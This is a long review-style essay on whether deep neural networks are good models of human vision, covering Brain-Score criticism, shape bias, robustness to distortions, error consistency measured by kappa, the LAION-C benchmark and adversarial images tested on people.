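In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that common methods of comparison make networks look too human. They dispute the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision, a claim based largely on how well networks predict human errors and brain recordings. In what they call a *prediction-based experiment*, researchers give each network an overall score for its predictions across a varied set of pictures. In a *controlled experiment*, researchers change one property of the pictures at a time, for instance by replacing photographs with line drawings of the same objects, and see how the responses change.

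One system can predict another perfectly even if their mechanisms have nothing in common. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but it contains no springs or gears. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed how something similar can happen with vision. They added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that depended on the photograph's category, and trained a network, which learned to classify the pictures by the patch. They then used *representational similarity analysis* to compare the network with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex. This method measures how differently a system responds to each pair of pictures and correlates these differences between two systems.

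The network's score depended on where the patches were. For example, if the monkeys' neurons respond similarly to cars and planes but differently to fruit, placing the car and plane patches close together and the fruit patch far away gives the network's responses the same pattern. With patches arranged this way, the network scored about as high as one trained on ImageNet and on the unaltered photographs, even though it relied on a patch of pixels and the monkeys did not.

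Dujmović and colleagues needed the brain data to choose these positions, so their result shows only that a high score is possible without shared features, not that high scores usually come about this way. Bowers and colleagues also point to a naturally occurring confound. Shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, so a network's internal features for texture could predict brain responses to shape.

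They also question how stable the scores are. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, had two data sets for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. One network ranked in the top ten on one and below 110th on the other. Some of the behavioural data came from controlled experiments, but Brain-Score averages over the conditions, which hides the effect of each change to the pictures. Firestone criticises the same benchmark for the opposite reason, since a small child would probably score low on behaviour despite having a human brain. Both criticisms can be right, because confounds can raise an average score while irrelevant limits can lower it.

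The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published replies with the article. Schrimpf, a developer of the Brain-Score benchmark, and several co-authors object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives, and that they avoid public benchmarks. Bowers and colleagues do name alternatives, including an older theory that people recognise objects by their components. This theory explains a range of psychological findings, but it cannot take a photograph as input, so it cannot be tested on Brain-Score. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a model of vision must first be able to process any photograph or explain psychological findings. Bowers and colleagues claim that deep networks explain almost none of those findings.

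Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework for psychology. They think researchers can use these flexible models to study both the broad organisation of human cognition and individual phenomena, and can extend the models further. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept much of the criticism. They report that networks' strategies are moving further from people's as networks become larger and more accurate, which contradicts the expectation that better networks will come to share human features. But they want to improve networks' training data and learning algorithms rather than abandon them.

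### The same new objects

Perhaps people and networks differ only in experience. A network trained on ImageNet has learned from a million still photographs, while an adult has spent decades walking around objects and picking them up. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) suggested that the apparent differences may come mainly from the data rather than from how the two systems work internally.

If so, a change of environment should affect both in similar ways. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested this with objects that neither people nor networks had seen before. Each object belonged to one of five categories and consisted of coloured patches arranged in five bars. The arrangement of the bars, which the researchers call the shape, indicated the category, and so did a second feature that differed in each experiment: the position of one coloured patch, the colour of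 one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. Test pictures separated the two features. The table shows the expected accuracy of each way of classifying these pictures, counting the answer that fits the shape as correct except in the last row.

| Test picture | By shape | By the second feature | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features as in training | high | high | high |
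| Features from two different categories | high | low | medium |
| Shape only | high | low | high |
| Second feature only | low | high | high |

In each experiment, 25 people learned from 300 pictures, with feedback after each. When the second feature was patch position, bar colour or patch size, people relied on shape and learned nothing measurable about the second feature. This was true even when the shape was present in only 80% of the training pictures and the second feature in all of them. On pictures with only the second feature, they scored between 18% and 24%, where guessing would give 20%. ResNet-50 relied almost entirely on the second feature when it was the better predictor.

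The colour of the whole object was an exception. When colour was as reliable as shape, 12 people used shape and 13 used colour. When colour was more reliable than shape, only 7 used shape. Hardly anyone used both shape and colour.

Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape, so that people had only the non-shape feature to go by. People learned the colour of the whole object almost perfectly (99%) and patch size fairly well (52%), but stayed at chance for bar colour and patch position, while the network learned all four. Another group of people did no better with bar colour and patch position, even after the researchers told them what to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money.

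People could see the features they failed to learn. In a pilot study, they could point to where a patch had been, typically missing by a quarter of its width. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that memory was the obstacle, since finding the right bar colour means comparing five colours across many pictures. In Firestone's terms, that would be a limit on performance. But the same limit may determine which features people pick up in everyday life. An experiment that removed the memory limit, for example by letting people take notes, would treat people and networks more equally but reveal less about ordinary human vision.

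People also got less training than the network. They saw 300 pictures for a second each, while the network went through 2,000 repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to the more predictive feature with much more practice.

People also have years of experience in which shape was a good guide. To imitate this, Malhotra and colleagues used a ResNet-50 whose earlier training had made it rely more on shape. It still relied on the second feature when that was the better predictor, even when they let only the last of its 50 layers learn. The last layer can only combine what the others pass on, so those layers must still have carried information about patches and colours. This is good evidence that a network's preference for shape is much easier to undo than a person's. Some other kind of experience might still give a network a more lasting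 preference.

### Children

Another way to test the argument from experience is to study young children. If people cope with distorted pictures because they have seen so many, four-year-olds should do much worse than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The task was presented as a game in which a picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, slightly longer than in earlier experiments with adults, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and others were distorted to look smeared.

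The youngest children made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, but mainly in certain categories. For example, they recognised 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%, but they were nearly as good as adults with cars and planes. As the distortion increased, their accuracy fell by about the same proportion as that of adults. On distorted pictures they outperformed the networks trained only on ImageNet. Huber and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2020) with a similar result for four- and five-year-olds.

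Networks trained on far larger collections matched or exceeded people on these pictures. To compare the amounts of experience, Huber and colleagues estimated how many times children of each age had moved their eyes to a new point while awake. Someone who is awake for 12 hours a day and moves their eyes about 2.5 times a second reaches roughly 200 million movements by the age of five. For 13- to 15-year-olds the estimate was 779 million. The network closest to them in accuracy on distorted pictures had processed 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. Counting every eye movement as a new image makes the gap look smaller, since most views are nearly the same as the one before. But the gap depends on the method of counting. By one of the lower estimates, another network, trained on 14 million different pictures, had about as much experience as six- and seven-year-olds.

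People and networks with equal accuracy still behaved differently. When shape and texture conflicted, children of every age chose the shape at least 88% of the time, more often than any of the networks did. People of different ages also tended to make mistakes on the same noisy pictures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.36, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

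These results make it unlikely that people are robust simply because they have seen more pictures than networks have, but the kind of experience could still matter. Children see continuous scenes from their own point of view and can touch what they see, and Huber and colleagues suggest that imagination and dreams may provide further practice. The youngest children had also been learning for four years, and evolution may have prepared them before that. The choice of pictures may also have favoured people over networks, because the researchers used only those that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. They did this to spare the children frustration.

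### What a fair comparison must control

- The visual information that reaches each side, including what the screen and the eye remove.
- The possible answers, the number of guesses and the time allowed.
- The choice of test pictures. If researchers select them by what people can recognise, they should run the same selection for the network.
- Earlier experience, and the number of examples and repetitions in the experiment itself.
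- Understanding of the task. People need to know what the researchers are asking, and a network can learn it only from its training.
- Fatigue and motivation. An algorithm does not tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, but people do.
- Other features that could produce the same answers, which researchers have to vary separately.

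## Does fragility on distorted images shrink with scale, and are the remaining errors human ones?

Researchers can test the four views by measuring how many distorted photographs a network recognises and which ones it gets wrong. If networks converge on human features as they grow, larger networks should be closer to people on both measures.

If networks rely on shortcuts, they should improve mainly on distortions that the training data come to cover. Networks trained on similar data should also make the same mistakes, since they can all exploit the same coincidences. If networks instead rely on real features that people cannot see, they may overtake people without making the mistakes people make, because a distortion can destroy the features people use and leave the others intact. Critics of the comparisons expect the gap between networks and people to depend on test conditions, such as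 how long people may look at a picture.

### Three networks in 2018

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran twelve experiments with 82,880 trials in total. In each trial a person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and clicked on one of 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair or truck. The networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output, whereas the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages, so the researchers used the short exposure and the noise pattern to limit this feedback. To give the networks the same choice of answers, they added up the probabilities for all the ImageNet categories within each everyday one, so that every breed of dog counted as "dog".

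Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures did about as well as people when the researchers removed or swapped the colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur, rotation and smearing. As the distortions became stronger, the networks began to favour a few answers. ResNet-152 called almost every very noisy picture a bottle, while people kept spreading their answers over all 16 categories.

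Training networks on distorted pictures removed the human advantage, but only for the distortions in the training set. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on it by a wide margin. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise.

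Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of image and tested them on a type of noise left out of the training. The networks were between 11% and 14% accurate, compared with 6.25% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise. This result strongly supports the shortcut view's prediction about coverage. But the networks had learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet, so the experiment could not show how networks trained on a much larger and more varied collection would perform.

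### Fifty-two networks in 2021

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021) tested whether newer networks had caught up with people. They used 17 sets of altered pictures, on which 90 people completed 85,120 trials. Twelve sets used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers kept the 200-millisecond exposure and the 16 categories, but now showed the same pictures to several people, which let them compare mistakes picture by picture.

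Of the 52 networks, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others differed in design, training method or amount of training data, which went up to 940 million pictures. The table shows a selection. "Raw agreement" is the share of pictures that a network and a person both got right or both got wrong, and error consistency corrects this share for chance.

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
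|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL, a convolutional network | 940 million | 69.8% | 75.2% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% | 59.7% | 0.165 |

The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. On average, ViT-L was slightly more accurate than people, and Noisy Student was much more accurate. The amount of training data had the largest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on very large datasets beat a more modern transformer trained on ImageNet alone.

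Changes in training method often mattered less than they first seemed to. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled pictures, coped unusually well with noise and low contrast. But its training also used cropped and recoloured copies of each picture, and Geirhos and colleagues found the same robustness in networks trained on the same copies with ordinary labels.

These accuracies favour the networks because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a person might recognise a noisy picture after a longer look. The results therefore show that large networks outperform people who get only a brief look, not that they outperform human vision in general.

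### Agreement on individual pictures

Error consistency, the measure that Huber and colleagues also used with children, is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the raw agreement, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two observers' accuracies, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their mistakes were independent. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

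Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree by chance on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of the pictures. If they actually agree on 93%, then

$$\kappa=\frac{0.93-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx0.26.$$

In a test of 1,000 pictures, two observers each make 50 mistakes, and 15 of these are on the same pictures, where chance would produce two or three. The observers are both right or both wrong on 93% of the pictures, but 35 of each observer's 50 mistakes are on pictures that the other got right.

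Noisy Student had the highest raw agreement with people of all 52 networks, mostly because both were usually right. Its error consistency, which corrects for this, was one of the lower ones, below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP had the highest error consistency, but it was still lower than that between people.

People were more accurate than the networks on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On these sets, a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, and on sketches, CLIP and SWSL even agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where the best networks had overtaken people, the more accurate networks' mistakes were no more human-like than those of the others.

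Scale alone does not explain CLIP's result, since Noisy Student learned from a dataset of similar size. To find out what made CLIP different, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on these labels, but it was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did badly on the distorted images, so learning from captions was not enough either. CLIP's advantage seems to have come from a combination of design and training method.

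Networks agreed much more with one another than with people. The table gives the error consistency between a standard ResNet-50 and three other networks. Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a painting.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painting style | Outlines | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
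| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Networks of different designs trained on the same pictures mostly shared more mistakes than networks of a single design trained on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data find the same shortcuts. The table fits that explanation, but it would look the same if the networks had learned the same faint but real features. Either way, it is evidence against the idea that the networks' design is the main reason their mistakes differ from people's.

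Another pattern in the scores supports the faint-feature account. The 2021 study included five versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, which should make a network give up non-robust features. The training made the networks' mistakes somewhat more human, as error consistency with people rose at every step, from 0.178 with none to 0.240 with the most. It also made the networks less robust to ordinary distortions. Accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 54.5% to 50.1% over the same range, and turning a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

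### Unequal accuracies and sampling error

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a concrete meaning. Suppose a network copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a share $c$ of the pictures. On the rest it is right or wrong at random, at the same rate as the person. The two agree on all the copied pictures and on a share $p_{\text{exp}}$ of the others:

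$$p_{\text{obs}}=c+(1-c)\,p_{\text{exp}}.$$

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives $\kappa=c$. A network that copied 26% of the person's results would therefore have a kappa of 0.26.

This simple reading requires equal accuracies. When accuracies differ, kappa cannot reach 1, however similar the mistakes are. If a person is right on 70% of the pictures and a network is right on 90%, they disagree on 20% of the pictures even when the network fails only on pictures that the person also gets wrong. The expected agreement is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66\%$, so kappa can be at most $(0.80-0.66)/0.34\approx0.41$. If the network makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 whatever the person does.

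This limit may explain part of the difference between the two groups of pictures in the 2021 study. Improving a network brought it closer to human accuracy where people were ahead, which raised the highest possible kappa, but moved it further from human accuracy where the networks were ahead, which lowered that maximum. The progress on sketches and silhouettes is therefore weaker evidence of human features than it appears, and the lack of progress on the other twelve sets is weaker evidence against them. The effect of adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because those networks made more human mistakes while their accuracy fell further below the human average.

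Two people usually have similar accuracies, so Klein and colleagues expect them to get higher agreement scores than a person and a network, even before their individual mistakes are considered. Unequal accuracies probably don't explain the whole gap, since CLIP came closest to people in accuracy but still agreed with them less than they agreed with one another.

Estimating kappa precisely also takes many pictures. To measure its uncertainty, Klein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the recorded answers with replacement and recalculated kappa each time. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 pictures, the middle 95% of the estimates covered a range of about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study. But the 2021 scores are averages over many conditions, which makes them more stable than a single score.

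When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data with this method, the general difference between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Small differences in error consistency, such as that between SWSL (0.237) and ViT-L (0.206), therefore deserve little weight when ranking networks.

They recommend tests on which people get half the pictures right, because kappa then equals the share of copied results, whatever the network's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but a very accurate network will still have a low kappa, because a network that is right 90% of the time cannot have copied more than a fifth of the results of someone who is right half the time.

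### Distortions that are rare on the web

The 2021 results do not show whether large training sets make networks robust in general or simply contain the test distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, suspect that much of the progress comes from familiarity with the distortions. Web collections contain many grainy, blurred and badly compressed photographs, as well as pictures taken in snow or fog. The researchers searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, for the distortions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar examples. A test with these distortions is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but much less so for one trained on web pictures.

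Familiarity cannot be the only reason for the progress, given Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results with CLIP. To test robustness with less overlap, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should hardly ever occur online:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of a picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- *Glitched* shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
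- *Luminance checkerboard* makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. By one statistical measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION pictures and ImageNet-C is about 40. The researchers calculated this distance from CLIP's internal features, so it measures how unusual the images are for CLIP, which is the relevant standard here.

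They tested 58 vision networks and two multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. Nineteen students each sorted 600 pictures into 16 categories in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier studies, so the objection that people had only a glance is much weaker here. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The row for the best person uses the score of whoever did best on each distortion.

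| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| EVA-G, best network overall | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
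| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was still far behind people, but EVA-G, a large transformer trained on tens of millions of pictures, was 20 points ahead of the average person. The strongest networks did well on distortions that their designers had almost certainly never used, which is a serious problem for the prediction that networks improve only on distortions in their training data.

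However, EVA-G's overall lead depends on which distortions Li and colleagues chose. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitched pictures, EVA-G and people were nearly tied, with EVA-G averaging 57.7% and the average person 55.1%. On the other three distortions, EVA-G averaged 77.2% and people 38.8%.

Covering an object with shapes or stickers impairs people's recognition much more than networks', whereas rebuilding the whole picture from tiles impairs both about equally. This uneven pattern suggests that people and networks use different information. The weakest sticker distortion hides about two thirds of the object, and the strongest hides 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks succeed by using the background visible between the stickers.

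If they are right, a network can do well on distorted pictures by using a shortcut. A distortion changes how a photograph looks but leaves the cow on the grass, so a network that relies on the grass to identify the cow may lose less accuracy than a person who looks for the cow itself. Distortion tests can therefore reveal rules that depend on fine detail but are poorly suited to revealing rules that depend on context.

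Some of the pictures that both people and networks failed to recognize still contained enough information to identify the object. After Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer further on pictures with the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on new mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The researchers think this network probably used features unlike those people use. The improvement is what one would expect if photographs contain many useful patterns that people cannot see.

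Error consistency between people and networks was at most about 0.4, similar to the values for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that better scores on such tests now mean less human-like vision. Their error-consistency data alone are not enough to support that conclusion. Only one person gave an answer for each picture, so the data don't show how much people would have agreed with one another. Unequal accuracies also limit how high kappa, the measure of error consistency, can be. With all the checkerboard pictures pooled, a network that is right on 97.2% and a person who is right on 53.1% cannot have a kappa above 0.06, even if the network fails only where the person does. The unequal accuracies are better evidence that people and networks use different features.

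### Ordering distortions by human difficulty

Averages over many distortions also mix pictures that people find easy with pictures that nobody can recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 picture sets from 2021 and put every distortion, at every strength, on a single scale of human difficulty. They converted each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 100%, and calculated

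$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}.$$

The numerator is the change in people's mean logit, and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures. On those pictures the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, would have a score of $(0.85-2.14)/0.28\approx-4.6$.

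The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People were only guessing in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with networks. Earlier studies sometimes included such pictures in their averages, even though mistakes on them mean little. The grouping also reflects human vision, since people's confusions between categories depended more on how difficult a distortion was than on its type.

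The researchers compared 31 networks with people using error consistency and *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong label for pictures that both get wrong. Both measures are corrected for chance. The researchers averaged them and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people, so a score of 1 would mean that a network agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

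No network came close to that level. Which networks did best depended on the difficulty:

| Distortions | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Near: people's accuracy falls moderately | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far: people's accuracy falls severely | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, a similar system that learned partly from computer-written captions. With strong blur and uniform noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave both shape and texture partly intact, so a network that uses texture can still fail on many of the same pictures as a person who uses shape. Once the distortion destroys the texture, the network and the person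 fail on different pictures. A network that makes the same mistakes as people on slightly noisy pictures may therefore be using different features from the ones people use.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of network design, because the convolutional networks learned only from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from far larger collections of captioned images. The human baseline is also somewhat rough because most conditions had only four participants, though it helps that different people had similar accuracies.

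The networks do better on misclassification agreement. For the distortions that Xu and colleagues plotted in most detail, several networks in the near group came close to the human level. When one of these networks and a person both misidentified a picture, they often mistook it for the same thing. This implies that they use some of the same features, since a blurred bear that looks like a dog to both must have something doglike that both respond to. The networks differed from people more in which pictures they got wrong.

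### Multimodal models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between the average and the best person on LAION-C, but both models are from 2024. Studies from 2026 test newer multimodal models on related tasks, though not on recognising distorted objects.

*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the distortion in a picture. The best of 18 models was right 61.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 51.6%, compared with 60.2% for the average person. A majority vote among people reached 65.7%, but that comparison used only 233 pictures, so the true figure could be between about 59% and 72%. Naming a distortion is a different skill from recognising objects despite it. A system could recognise objects well precisely because it discards the noise, and so be unable to identify the noise reliably.

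Models and people differ more clearly on unusual scenes. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) used pictures in which one object no longer fitted the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Most models were better at detecting the problem when the object was far away than when it was close, by more than 15 percentage points. People did best at medium distances and about equally well with near and far objects. The models therefore differed from people in which cases were hard for them, as well as in how many they solved.

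Models now make mistakes much less often when they describe ordinary scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared older systems' descriptions of a set of pictures with those of newer multimodal models. The newer models less often missed objects, misidentified them or described things that were not there. The only type of error that remained significant was relying on the wrong regions of the picture, which suggests that the models sometimes base a description on different parts of a picture than people do.

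### An experiment that could decide between the views

Researchers would need to vary the amount of training data while keeping the network's design and training method fixed, for example by training the same design separately on one million, 30 million and one billion pictures. The test should use distortions invented after those collections were made, and half of the objects should appear against unusual backgrounds, so that a network couldn't score well by relying on familiar distortions or the usual context. Several people should label every picture, with enough time to look, and researchers should compare mistakes only in conditions where people and networks are about equally accurate. Because kappa is noisy, each condition would need thousands of pictures.

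If error consistency rose with scale towards the level found between people, that would be strong evidence that better networks come to use the features people use. The faint-feature view predicts that accuracy will rise on new distortions while error consistency stays low. If accuracy rose only on familiar distortions or usual backgrounds, the shortcut view would explain the results better. If even the smaller networks agreed with people once accuracy and viewing time were matched, much of the gap measured since 2018 would be due to how researchers made the comparison.

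## Are people and networks sensitive to the same image changes?

Researchers can also use a network to compute changes to an image, whereas noise and blur are not designed to affect any particular network. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but should leave a person's answer unchanged. Conversely, a *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network layer as a given natural image but may look quite different to a person.

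The star-and-moon task shows why both tests are useful. Suppose a network labels a picture "star" whenever it has many white pixels. Shrinking the star changes the label, although a person still sees a star, which reveals that the network relies on the number of white pixels and people don't. If the star's white pixels are instead scattered across the picture, a person sees only specks, but the network still labels it "star". This shows that the network doesn't use the arrangement of the pixels, which people rely on.

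### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perturbations that fool networks also affect people. This is the experiment with the simulated retina that Firestone cites. The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. In most conditions, no colour value changed by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could notice such changes, but with enough time they generally still recognised the original object.

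Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some cat pictures had a perturbation towards "dog", and some dog pictures had one towards "cat". As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. The inverted perturbations were just as strong, but they changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations. The upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

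Most people were less accurate with the upright perturbations than in the control condition. This was true of 22 of 35 people shown cats and dogs, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown broccoli and cabbage.

An upright perturbation might cause mistakes just by covering an important part of the animal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit. People made mistakes on 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that covered details may explain some of the effect.

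Another of Elsayed and colleagues' conditions is harder to explain this way. They perturbed a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "dog" or "cat", with slightly larger changes of up to 40, and made people choose between the two. People picked the target more than half the time in all three groups of categories. Covering part of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so the perturbations must have contained something that looked slightly more like the target than the other answer.

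Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people do better with more time. Feedback between brain areas may correct the first impression. Or people may still be vulnerable even with more time, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without such feedback.

### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people time to look at each image and usually asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and objects with misleading surface textures. In one experiment, people were not told about the machine and were just asked "What is this?"

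Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of people matched the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, instead calculated how often people matched the network on average. The table gives both measures.

| Pictures and choice of answers | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
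|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like patterns, eight to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
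| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses on all 48 patterns will match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network by this method, since about 26% would get at least two matches and 37% exactly one. The real participants did better, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched the network on even half of the patterns.

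Much of the agreement came from a few patterns that resembled their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. Easy alternatives also raised agreement. One pattern, a glowing orange curve, had the label "volcano", which is an obvious choice if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves. Dujmović and colleagues replaced those other labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten patterns with four labels each, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones; chance was 25%.

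The researchers picked the similar-looking alternatives by eye to tempt people away from the network's answer, so the lower figure may understate agreement, just as the higher one overstates it. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they generated new static-like patterns and asked people which of three best matched a category, with photographs of that category for comparison. People performed at chance, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single pattern, although the networks had labelled all of them with confidence.

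Agreement among networks did not make a pattern more meaningful to people either. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns that ten networks mostly labelled the same way. With similar-looking alternatives, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. This counts against assuming that people use a feature just because many networks do.

Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between an image that looks like something and one that looks as if it *is* that thing. They don't claim that people would spontaneously see a volcano in an orange curve. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A network's fixed labels can't capture this difference. But a network that assigns "volcano" more than 99% confidence when "lighter" is also available must be using something more specific than the colour and curve that people use.

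### Small perturbations with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether faint perturbations influence people at all, even too weakly to change what they recognise. They made two versions of the same photograph and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, people might see two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Sometimes they had to choose the more cat-like picture and sometimes the more truck-like one, so someone who always chose the sharper or cleaner picture could not get both questions right.

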